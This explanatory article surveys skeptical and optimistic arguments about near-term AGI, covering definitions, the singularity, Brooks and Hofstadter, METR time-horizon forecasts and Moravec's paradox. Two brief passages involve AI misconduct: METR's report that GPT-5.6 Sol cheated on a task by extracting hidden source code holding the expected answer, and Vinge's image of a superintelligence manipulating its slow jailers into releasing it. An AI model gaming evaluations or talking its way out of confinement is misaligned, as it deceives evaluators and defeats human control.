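# Skeptical Arguments About Near-Term Artificial General Intelligence: Rodney Brooks, Douglas Hofstadter and Their Critics

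## What AGI and the singularity mean, and who doubts them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do the range of intellectual work that people do, as opposed to a system built for one job such as playing chess or filtering spam. The singularity is a predicted point after which machines smarter than people drive change too fast for people to foresee. Some researchers and company heads think AGI is a few years off or already here. Others think it is many decades away, and a few think nobody can build it. Two of the best-known doubters are Rodney Brooks, who has built robots since the 1980s, and Douglas Hofstadter, who has studied how people think by analogy for about as long. Hofstadter largely changed his mind in 2023.

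According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001 for the title of a book by Ben Goertzel. Nobody fixed its meaning then. The field's founders had likewise adopted the term "artificial intelligence" in the mid-1950s without formally defining it, as Brooks has noted.

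### Neural networks and large language models

Nearly every system in this dispute is a neural network, a program made of many simple units. Each unit takes in numbers, gives some more weight than others, adds them up and passes on the result. Programmers start with random weights, show the network an example, measure how far its output is from the correct one, and then adjust every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After enough rounds, the network does well on cases that weren't in its training examples, although nobody wrote down the rule it follows or can easily work it out from the weights.

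A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Given "the kettle was empty, so she filled it with", a good model assigns most of the probability to "water". To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and predicts again. Developers then train it further by rewarding answers that people prefer and correctly completed tasks, and connect it to tools such as a web browser so that it can do jobs with many steps. Engineers increasingly train robots in a similar way, using end-to-end learning to turn camera images into motor commands with few hand-designed steps in between.

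People disagree about whether predicting words could ever amount to general intelligence. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks it already has. Predicting text well takes a good deal of knowledge about the world as well as grammar, and he told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), that "we got AGI when we started to have language". Joscha Bach, who researched AGI before it was fashionable, gave Musser the opposite answer. He thinks a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and have read far less, but would still learn and reason better.

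### Three strengths of AGI

The weakest definition in common use covers the cognitive work a person can do at a computer. Google DeepMind's "levels of AGI" are an example. They compare a machine with skilled people across a wide range of non-physical tasks. "Competent" AGI matches the median skilled person, and "expert" AGI matches the 90th percentile (Todd, *Do we already have AGI?*, 2026). Physical ability makes a system more general on this scale but is not required (*Defining AI Agents*, 2026). *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead sets the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides that standard into ten abilities worth ten points each and deliberately leaves out motor skills and touch. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term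 memories.

A stronger definition covers all economically valuable work. Its usual source is OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Charter uses "most", not "all", and does not mention manual work, but nursing, wiring and cooking are economically valuable, so the definition at full strength must include them. Such a machine would need more than a list of physical skills. According to *Physical AI* (2026), its generality would depend on how far it could apply its skills beyond the conditions its makers had prepared it for, to new objects, tools and even bodies.

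The most demanding definition of AGI requires a mind like a human's. Goertzel and his co-editor Cassio Pennachin wrote of a program that controls itself "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and dispositions". Burnell and colleagues measure only what a system can accomplish, not how. This is sensible for a test, but it means that no score on their ten faculties could show that a machine thinks as people do.

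Whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which the company began to release on September 3, 2026, counts as AGI depends on the definition. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that "for me personally, I do think we're there". Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. Neither gave a definition or a test, an omission that the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) criticizes. Earlier in the year, however, Brockman had described AGI as an AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person does with a computer, though with uneven skill (R&D World, *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*). Astra arguably meets that standard. OpenAI reports that it solves 97.6% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% of OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. But it fails the test proposed by Steve Wozniak, Apple's co-founder,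 which is to walk into a stranger's house and make a cup of coffee. Astra can write out the steps, but it has no hands to carry them out, so it also can't work as an electrician or a line cook. None of these scores measures whether it has anything like a human mind.

Even the pass is generous, because OpenAI's own figure for Astra on another benchmark, AutomationBench, is 41.4%. That is hard to reconcile with "almost any" task and plainly short of "all". Huang set a low bar earlier in 2026 when he said that AGI already existed, meaning an AI agent that could make a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

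Small changes in wording can also move a forecast by decades. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites a survey in which AI experts gave 2047 as the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the same survey, the date for an even chance of the full automation of labor was 2116, 69 years later, although the two descriptions sound almost alike. Aguilera Briones also used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Of the five families of definition he tried, the claim held only under the one based on task performance. He chose the families and did the scoring himself, so this is more a demonstration than a measurement, but Astra's case suggests he is right that the answer depends on the definition.

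Some would drop the term. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in 2026 that "AGI" worked well enough while every real system was far from every definition, but stopped working once systems had met some definitions and were still well short of others. She would rather people named the milestone they mean, such as fully automated AI research. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, go further in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) and ask whether human beings are general at all. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus draw nearly the opposite lesson in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026). They hold that for years the term had a stable meaning, which was flexible competence that carries over to unfamiliar situations, and that people with commercial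 motives have since weakened it. The history only half supports them, because one of the oldest definitions, Goertzel's self-governing program with worries and feelings, described a different and much stranger target.

### The singularity

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, supplied the argument behind the singularity. In an early version, Good (1962) proposed that if people could build a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard and could not play draughts, they could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby at many times the cost. With a little more money, they could build one with that of the baby Newton. They could then educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and cheaper machine. Good thought there would be "an explosive development in science" at that stage.

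His better-known version, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those could design better ones still, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who quote the line often leave out that condition. He thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one within the twentieth century. His guess that it would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" has held up much better than that date. He also wanted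 the machine built, and his summary opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the singularity its name. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described it as a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He argued that people solve problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can run what-ifs in their heads, and that minds greater than ours would outpace us in the same way. He named four routes: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that "wake up" along with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Because AI enthusiasts had been promising such things for thirty years, he gave specific dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005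 or after 2030." The inventor Ray Kurzweil later brought the idea to a much wider public, predicting human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045.

### Three claims and four kinds of doubt

Good and Vinge each claimed that people can build a machine at least as intelligent as themselves, that they will do it soon, and that runaway improvement will follow. Each claim needs its own support. For example, Vinge based his predicted date mostly on the steady improvement of computer hardware, which is little evidence of what a machine would do once it was running.

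The third claim needs a premise that Good did not defend: that each machine can design one better than itself by a margin that does not shrink. An anonymous reader made this objection in a comment on runamock's *Smarter-than-Human Intelligence & The Singularity Summit* (2007), a notice on the technology site Slashdot, and a simple calculation supports it. Suppose that a designer of ability *x* can at best build a machine of ability 40 + 0.75*x*. A person at 100 builds a machine at 115, which builds one at about 126, which builds one at about 135. Every machine is better than its maker, but the series approaches 160 and never passes it. Nobody knows how a designer's ability really relates to that of the best machine it can build, so one can accept everything Good wrote about the first machine and still deny that an explosion would follow.

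Doubters hold at least four different views: that nobody can build AGI, that it is far off, that the change will be gradual, and that it is no danger. The first view implies that AGI will not arrive soon, but the four are otherwise largely independent, and people hold them in odd combinations.

The philosopher John Searle, whom Vinge names with the physicist Roger Penrose as the respected critics of machine intelligence, argued that running a program is never enough for understanding. Someone can agree and still fear that a program that understands nothing will break into a power station. Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI arrived with the first LLMs. No intelligence explosion came with them, so on his definition AGI and gradual change have already occurred together. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, expected superhuman machines soon and considered them a threat, but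 thought rules or physical confinement would let people use their results safely. Vinge disagreed, writing that a prisoner locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly would, within a few years of the prisoner's own time, give them some "helpful advice" that led to his release.

The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers discounted the danger for an unusual reason. In *What about the Singularity?*, Kuipers (2006) supposed that his laboratory finished a human-level AI on a Friday at noon and left it running for the weekend. If it thought a million times faster than a person, those 72 hours would give it more than 8,200 subjective years. He admitted that this frightened him on some days, but on the whole it did not, because he thought the machine would most likely have gone insane from boredom by Monday. He granted that a machine that fast was possible, so his reason for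 not worrying has nothing to do with how hard AI is.

A person can also believe that AGI is a century away and still expect it to be a catastrophe. A longer wait would only give people more time to prepare.

### Rodney Brooks

Brooks, an Australian born in 1954, joined the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1984 and ran its AI laboratory for a decade. He became known for insect-like robots that reacted directly to what they sensed and kept no detailed inner model of the world. In 1990 he co-founded iRobot, which went on to sell the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In 2008 he co-founded Rethink Robotics, which made factory robots designed to work safely beside people and closed in 2018. Robust.AI, his company since 2019, makes robotic carts for warehouses. He has also long written about the field's hopes. In March 1988 he published a column on the subject in a manufacturing magazine, and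 in August 2025 he reprinted it on his blog under the title "AI: great expectations".

Rodney Brooks has never thought AGI impossible. In his 2002 book *Flesh and Machines*, he argued that people are machines, which leaves no barrier in principle to building another. But he thinks AGI is far off, and has held this view most firmly since he began publishing dated predictions in 2018. He wrote in *The Origins of “Artificial Intelligence”* that "we have hardly even gotten started". He also expects change to be gradual, and called his talk at the 2007 Singularity Summit "The Singularity: A Period, Not an Event". In 2014 he wrote that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI at any time in the next few hundred years. Anyone who rejects his timeline for AGI has no reason to accept that reassurance.

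### Douglas Hofstadter

Hofstadter, born in 1945 and for most of his career a professor at Indiana University, became famous with *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a book of 1979 about how a self may arise from parts that have none. It won a Pulitzer Prize. His research since then has been on analogy, which he regards as the core of thinking. With his student Melanie Mitchell he built Copycat, a program that solves puzzles such as this one: if *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *xyz* change to? The rule "replace the last letter with the next one" breaks down at *z*, and the fun lies in what a mind does then. (One elegant answer is *wyz*, which treats the second string as a mirror image of the first.)

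Hofstadter too always thought that a machine could in principle have a mind, since in his view the pattern of activity matters and the material does not. He was equally sure that such a machine was very far off, because he thought the human mind far more intricate than enthusiasts allowed, but LLMs impressed him so much that he gave up this second belief in 2023. He was never comfortable with the prospect, and in 2000 he organized a public debate at Stanford on whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity. His doubts were about a humanlike mind, whereas Brooks usually has in view a machine that can do physical work, so a system like Astra could weaken Hofstadter's doubts with almost no effect on Brooks's.

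## The case that AGI is near

People who expect AGI soon mostly argue from a trend. They choose a quantity that has grown steadily for years, decide what level would match a person, and calculate when the trend will reach it. In the 1990s the quantity was computing power. Since 2025 it has usually been the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete.

### Computing power and the brain

In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Hans Moravec (1998), a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated how fast a computer would have to be to do what a brain does. Nobody understood the whole brain well enough to calculate this directly, so he started with the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, because roboticists had written programs that did a similar job. About a million nerve fibers leave the retina, and each signals edges and movement in its own patch of the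 image about ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so Moravec calculated that matching the retina would take 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or a billion, instructions per second. That is 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take 100 million MIPS.

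Moravec used chess as a rough check on his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec found it plausible that even Kasparov's brain worked at only a thirtieth of its full efficiency on a problem as strange as chess.

Turning the brain estimate into a date requires a price and a doubling time. According to Moravec's *Rise of the Robots*, Apple's 1999 iBook cost $1,600 and ran at a little over 500 MIPS. His figure for the brain is 200,000 times as high, which is about 17.6 doublings. If the computing power that $1,600 buys doubles every 18 months, it reaches the brain figure after about 26 years, in 2026. A doubling time of one year gives 2017, and two years gives 2034 or 2035. Even a large error in the brain estimate changes the date fairly little.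 If a brain needs a hundred times as much computing power as Moravec thought, that adds 6.6 doublings, which delays the 2026 date by ten years.

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, predicted that cheap machines would have enough computing power to match the brain in the 2020s. His forecast about hardware has held up well. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale in 2022 for $1,599, performs about 80 trillion arithmetic operations a second, close to the 100 trillion instructions a second he estimated for the brain, although these operations are simpler and more uniform than the instructions he was counting.

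Graphics cards did not produce AGI in 2022. Moravec's calculation gives a date for AGI only if enough hardware leads to the necessary software. He thought it would because AI programs had tended to improve at the pace at which researchers got faster machines. Through the 1970s and 1980s roboticists had about 1 MIPS to work with, a thousandth of what he thought a retina needed. That explains why their robots saw badly, but not what program someone with 100 million MIPS should run. The estimate also covers only the computation needed to run a brain that has already learned, and training a neural network takes far more computation than using it once. Moravec seems to have allowed for a delay, since *Rise of the Robots* gives 2050 as the date when robots with brains of this power would start to rival people.

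Advances in hardware have led to advances in software to some extent, so the premise has held up better than its critics expected. Neural networks were decades old when faster chips and more data made them work well, though people still had to invent the LLM.

Kurzweil extrapolated similarly. His "law of accelerating returns" holds that information technologies improve exponentially, and that when one kind of hardware reaches its limits, another takes over. Since the late 1990s, he has predicted human-level AI by 2029. He expected scientists to develop the software by studying the brain in enough detail to copy its methods. He dates the singularity later because he ties it to the total quantity of machine intelligence. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he calculated that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence at the time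 he was writing.

### Kurzweil's record

Hofstadter complained that Kurzweil mixed solid ideas with crazy ones. Kurzweil judges his own record more favorably, and he reviewed it at length in *How My Predictions Are Faring*. He told Fortune (2017) that of 147 predictions he made in the late 1990s about the year 2009, 86% were correct, and 78% were correct to the exact year. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports that he marked 89 of 108 predictions from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* as entirely correct and 13 more as essentially correct.

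Other people have graded Kurzweil's predictions much less generously. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, nine volunteers judged 42% of his predictions for 2009 true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. Another group of volunteers judged 30% true and 57% false. For *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), volunteers judged more than half of his 1999 predictions for 2019 strongly wrong.

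Kurzweil and other graders score his predictions differently partly because the wording is vague. His own example of a failed prediction is self-driving cars by 2009, and he told Fortune that even this was "not completely wrong", because experimental ones existed. A grader who took the prediction to mean cars that people could buy would call it plainly false.

Four in ten correct is a respectable result for predictions made ten years ahead, but it is less than half the accuracy he claims. His accuracy was lower for predictions made twenty years ahead, and he chose 2029 about thirty years in advance. His record is therefore a poor reason to believe in that date. What AI systems have done since then is a better basis for finding 2029 plausible now.

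### How METR measures a time horizon

The measurement that most people now extrapolate comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the system works on them. A system usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person would.

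METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. The researchers assemble over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a program can mark automatically. They pay professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of them, and take the geometric mean of the successful times. They then give an LLM the tools it needs and run it six times on each task. Finally, they fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* also describes. One can write the curve as

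p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. For an 80% chance, *t* has to be *h* divided by 4^(1/b), so if *b* is 1 the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% one. This is about what METR found for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026: roughly 4 hours at 80% and at least 16 hours at 50%.

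Horizons have grown very quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the original ChatGPT), 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. From 2019 to early 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, and more recent measurements suggest it is doubling about every four months.

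The newest figures come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on November 20, 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. He takes both numbers from another news outlet, The Information, so they deserve some caution.

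A working month is about 167 hours, so going from a 16-hour horizon to a one-month horizon takes about 3.4 doublings. That would take about 14 months if the horizon doubles every four months, or about 24 if it doubles every seven. Counting from early 2026, models would reach a one-month horizon in 2027 or the first half of 2028. If Astra's horizon was already 40 hours when OpenAI released it in September 2026, only about two doublings remained, and models would reach one month in spring or autumn 2027 at the same two rates. METR's extrapolation in 2025 put the date between late 2028 and early 2031, according to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025). The expected date is therefore now at least a year earlier.

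Forecasters have recently tended to guess too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and in March Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already felt much too conservative. If the report about Astra is right, the year's result was near the top of her range.

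### What the horizon leaves out

Succeeding half the time is a low standard for most jobs. The 50% figure is also an average across tasks, and the results vary widely from one task to another. When METR gave GPT-5 tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to its 50% horizon, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who could tell these groups apart in advance could make good use of such a system, unless they needed every task done. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

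The longest tasks are the hardest to measure, because METR has few of them and more often has to estimate how long they would take a person. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 66 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The worked example therefore starts at the limit of what METR could measure. The November update added much longer tasks to deal with this.

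In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend while allowing for errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. If METR overestimates every human time by the same proportion, every horizon is too long by that proportion, but the growth rate is the same. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which moves a forecast by about five months at the current pace. However, if METR's hardest tasks went to its fastest testers, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time would be wrong too. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias without more data from METR.

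Scoring models has also become difficult. METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it counted cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

A harder problem is whether success on these tasks carries over to other work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends in other areas, including self-driving and computer use, but the horizons themselves were very different in length. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. For someone who defines AGI as the ability to do all such work, the shortest horizon matters most, and the software horizon shows little about when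 the shortest one will be long enough.

Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than real jobs. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that they involve no other people or agents, rarely require careful use of a limited resource, and seldom carry a penalty for a single mistake. He also thinks METR used too few human testers and drew them from too narrow a group. METR agrees that its tasks are tidier. It likens its testers' completion times to those of a new hire who doesn't know the project, and has found that AI systems do much worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program checks it.

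The November update tested this with tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A plausible reason for the difference is that developers train models by rewarding correct results, which is much easier when a computer can check them.

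Records from inside AI companies support the same conclusion. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Projections from METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also argues that OpenAI's figure has grown far more slowly than the benchmark trend. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) partly supports him. From March to October 2026, the share of research tasks its systems completed unaided rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

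Fitting METR's kind of curve to those four percentages gives rough estimates of both horizons. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, while the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours, doubling every five months. So on real work AI systems are far behind their benchmark results and are becoming reliable slowly, but the range of things they can sometimes do is growing almost as fast as METR's chart suggests. The 80% horizon is the relevant one for replacing an employee, but someone who can check the output and throw away the failures can get a good deal of use out of systems on tasks near the 50% horizon.

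The trend also may not last. METR considered a logistic curve, which eventually levels off, and rejected it because the data show no sign of slowing. But a logistic curve looks exponential at first, so the same data would also fit a trend that is about to flatten. METR itself notes that when only the early part of the curve is available, tiny changes in the data lead to very different estimates of where it levels off.

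### Current forecasts

Daniel Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, which published the widely read scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. In November 2026 he wrote that the intelligence explosion seemed likely to happen in 2027 after all, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Mother Jones reports that even among people who worry about AI takeover, most expect the extreme dangers in a few years, not a few months, and that outsiders dispute many of their premises.

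AI researchers as a whole have given much later dates. AI Impacts, a research group, got the median dates of 2047 and 2116 by surveying 2,778 researchers in late 2023. Its previous survey, a year earlier, gave 2060 instead of 2047. The median moved 13 years in one year, so it is not a very firm estimate, and the researchers answered before AI systems could do most of what METR now measures.

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
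|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | An intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| METR's 2025 extrapolation | AI completes half of software tasks that take a person a month | Late 2028 to early 2031 |
| Kurzweil | Human-level AI | 2029 |
| Kurzweil | The singularity | 2045 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | An even chance of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |
| Moravec | Robot brains start to rival human intelligence | 2050 |
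| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | An even chance of the full automation of labor | 2116 |

Much of this spread arises because the forecasts are about different events. METR's extrapolation covers only software, while the survey's "every task" includes manual work. Kokotajlo's date also assumes that AI will speed up the research that produces better AI. If he is wrong about that, the growth in time horizons so far gives no reason to expect an intelligence explosion in 2027.

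*AI 2027* made claims specific enough to check, and they have had mixed results so far. In its fast scenario, AI systems would be able to complete software tasks by late 2026 that take people months. Two working months are 334 hours, about eight times the working week reported for Astra, so on this measure the scenario was at least three doublings, or about a year, too early. Naam finds a gap of more than a hundredfold when he compares the scenario with real research work. He adds that its authors had warned that benchmark tasks differ from real ones, and that they have since updated their forecasts.

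The scenario may have underestimated the pace of research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Zvi writes that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, several months earlier than in the scenario. His source is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

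## Brooks's argument from the difficulty of robotics

The trends that point to early AGI come almost entirely from tasks done on a computer. Brooks has spent his career on robots that move around and handle objects, which have improved far more slowly. His argument starts from a puzzle roboticists noticed decades ago about which tasks are hard for machines.

### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks people find hard, such as chess, are often easy for machines, while perception and movement are hard for machines. Moravec wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was fairly easy to get a computer to play draughts like an adult, but difficult or impossible to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Brooks and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky made much the same point in the 1980s.

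By 1965 computers could prove theorems in geometry, solve calculus problems and play good draughts. A few years later, researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and mechanical arms to their computers. Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, recalled that the results were a shock. Programs that reasoned did about as well as college freshmen, but the best programs for controlling a robot took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. Robots on wheels were no quicker. The Stanford Cart, which Moravec worked on until 1980, computed for about 15 minutes before each meter it moved. In *Robots That Rove* (Moravec, 1984), he wrote that it took about five hours to cross a large room, which was also how long its batteries lasted.

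By 1991 Carnegie Mellon had chess computers that ranked among the world's top 100 players, but a person had to type in the moves. Moravec thought a robot that could find and move the pieces would be complex and unreliable. He estimated that an average computer was a million times better than a person at arithmetic and a million times worse at perceiving the world and controlling movement.

His explanation was evolutionary. Our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection had time to organize large parts of the brain efficiently for those jobs. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and the brain does it badly. People failed to notice this because everyone can see and walk, which makes both look easy, and because nothing reasoned better than they did until there were computers.

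Moravec thought this showed how to build an intelligent machine. In *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (Moravec, 1980), he argued that roving vehicles were on the direct path to human equivalence, since nearly all intelligent animals are large and mobile. His best example was the octopus, which has a large brain and excellent eyes even though its ancestors separated from ours about a billion years ago, before brains or eyes existed. Most other mollusks are shellfish that stay in one place and have neither large brains nor excellent eyes.

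### "Elephants Don't Play Chess"

Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, used the same history to attack the AI of his day. Most researchers then accepted the symbol system hypothesis, which holds that intelligence consists of operations on symbols such as "box", "banana" and "above". They built programs that reasoned with these symbols and assumed that somebody else would later build a vision system to supply them. Brooks instead proposed the physical grounding hypothesis, which holds that an intelligent system must ground its representations in the physical world through its own sensors and movements. He wrote that "the world is its own best model" because it is always up to date and contains every detail.

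He supported this with a timeline of evolution. Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, fish 550 million years ago, the immediate predecessors of the great apes 18 million years ago and humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago. Writing is less than 5,000 years old. About 99.5% of the time since single cells appeared had passed before the great apes' predecessors emerged. Brooks concluded that language, reason and expert knowledge are "all rather simple" once a creature can move around in a changing environment and sense enough of it to survive and reproduce.

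The robots he built on this principle had layered control programs. Allen, the first, had a bottom layer that made it move away from obstacles and a second that sent it in a random direction every ten seconds or so. A third made it look for distant places and head toward them. The lower layers kept running when he added a higher one, so Allen could set off across a room and still dodge a person who stepped in front of it. Another program followed moving objects, including a pink plastic flamingo, without any internal representation of what an object was. When people objected that such robots could not do some more intellectual task, Brooks replied that it is unfair to say an elephant has no intelligence worth studying just because it does not play chess.

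The timeline is weaker evidence than it looks. About 3 billion of the 3.5 billion years had passed before the first fish, and for most of that time there were no animals at all, so those years are little evidence of how hard it is to see or walk. The 550 million years from fish to humans are still more than 200 times as long as humans have existed. But a skill can also appear late because it had no earlier use. Brooks himself considered that symbols might have been the key invention, since progress sped up once evolution had produced them. He rejected this explanation because robots that relied on symbols performed worse than his did. That was true in 1990, but both kinds of robot were very limited.

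Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, offers a better version of the evolutionary argument. He argues that for a skill to be hard to automate, it must be old and must also have mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction. Age alone is not enough, since basic communication is an old skill and computers exchange information far faster than people do. He estimates that the brain's connections hold about 100 terabytes of information and the human genome about 400 megabytes, so genes can specify only a general design and a way of learning, not the skills themselves. Engineers who lack that design can make up for it with far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. This would explain why chatbots came before household robots, since developers had an enormous supply of text but no similar supply of data on hand movements.

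The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that there is a paradox to explain. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he notes that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Noughts and crosses is easy for both people and machines, and predicting stock prices is hard for both, but researchers seldom discuss either kind of task. If they leave out both kinds, the remaining tasks will make human and machine difficulty look like opposites.

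Narayanan also offers a counterexample in object recognition, which was a standard illustration of the paradox until neural networks improved dramatically at it around 2012. Most of the ideas behind this improvement were older than Moravec's book, but the chips used to run them were new. So the paradox described the machines of 1988 fairly well, but it could not be used to predict when a hard task would become easy. A forecast about robot hands therefore needs evidence about robot hands in particular.

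### Sixty years of robot hands

*MH-1, a computer-operated mechanical hand* (Ernst, 1961) describes one of the earliest attempts. For his thesis at MIT, Heinrich Ernst connected an arm and hand to the TX-0 computer and had it pick up and stack blocks. In the mid-1960s engineers developed the parallel-jaw gripper, two fingers that move together and apart. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks says it is still the dominant robot hand. The German company Schunk sells more than 1,000 varieties. The only difference Brooks finds between the grippers he used at Stanford in the 1970s and those Rethink Robotics made four decades later is that the newer ones contain a camera.

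The main alternative is the suction cup, which holds an object by its surface using a partial vacuum created by a stream of compressed air. This works so well in warehouses that packaging has changed to suit it, and soft parcels are now common partly because suction cups can grab them quickly. Researchers have built many hands with jointed fingers, but Brooks says nobody has made one with the robustness, force and working life that industry needs.

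Some of the laboratory hands looked promising decades ago. Hillis (1981), in *Active Touch Sensing*, described a robot finger that recognized small objects using an artificial skin with hundreds of pressure sensors in a fingertip-sized area. Ten years later Moravec praised a three-fingered hand at MIT that could hold and turn bolts and eggs and handle a piece of string. He expected general-purpose robots that could clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients to arrive between 2000 and 2010.

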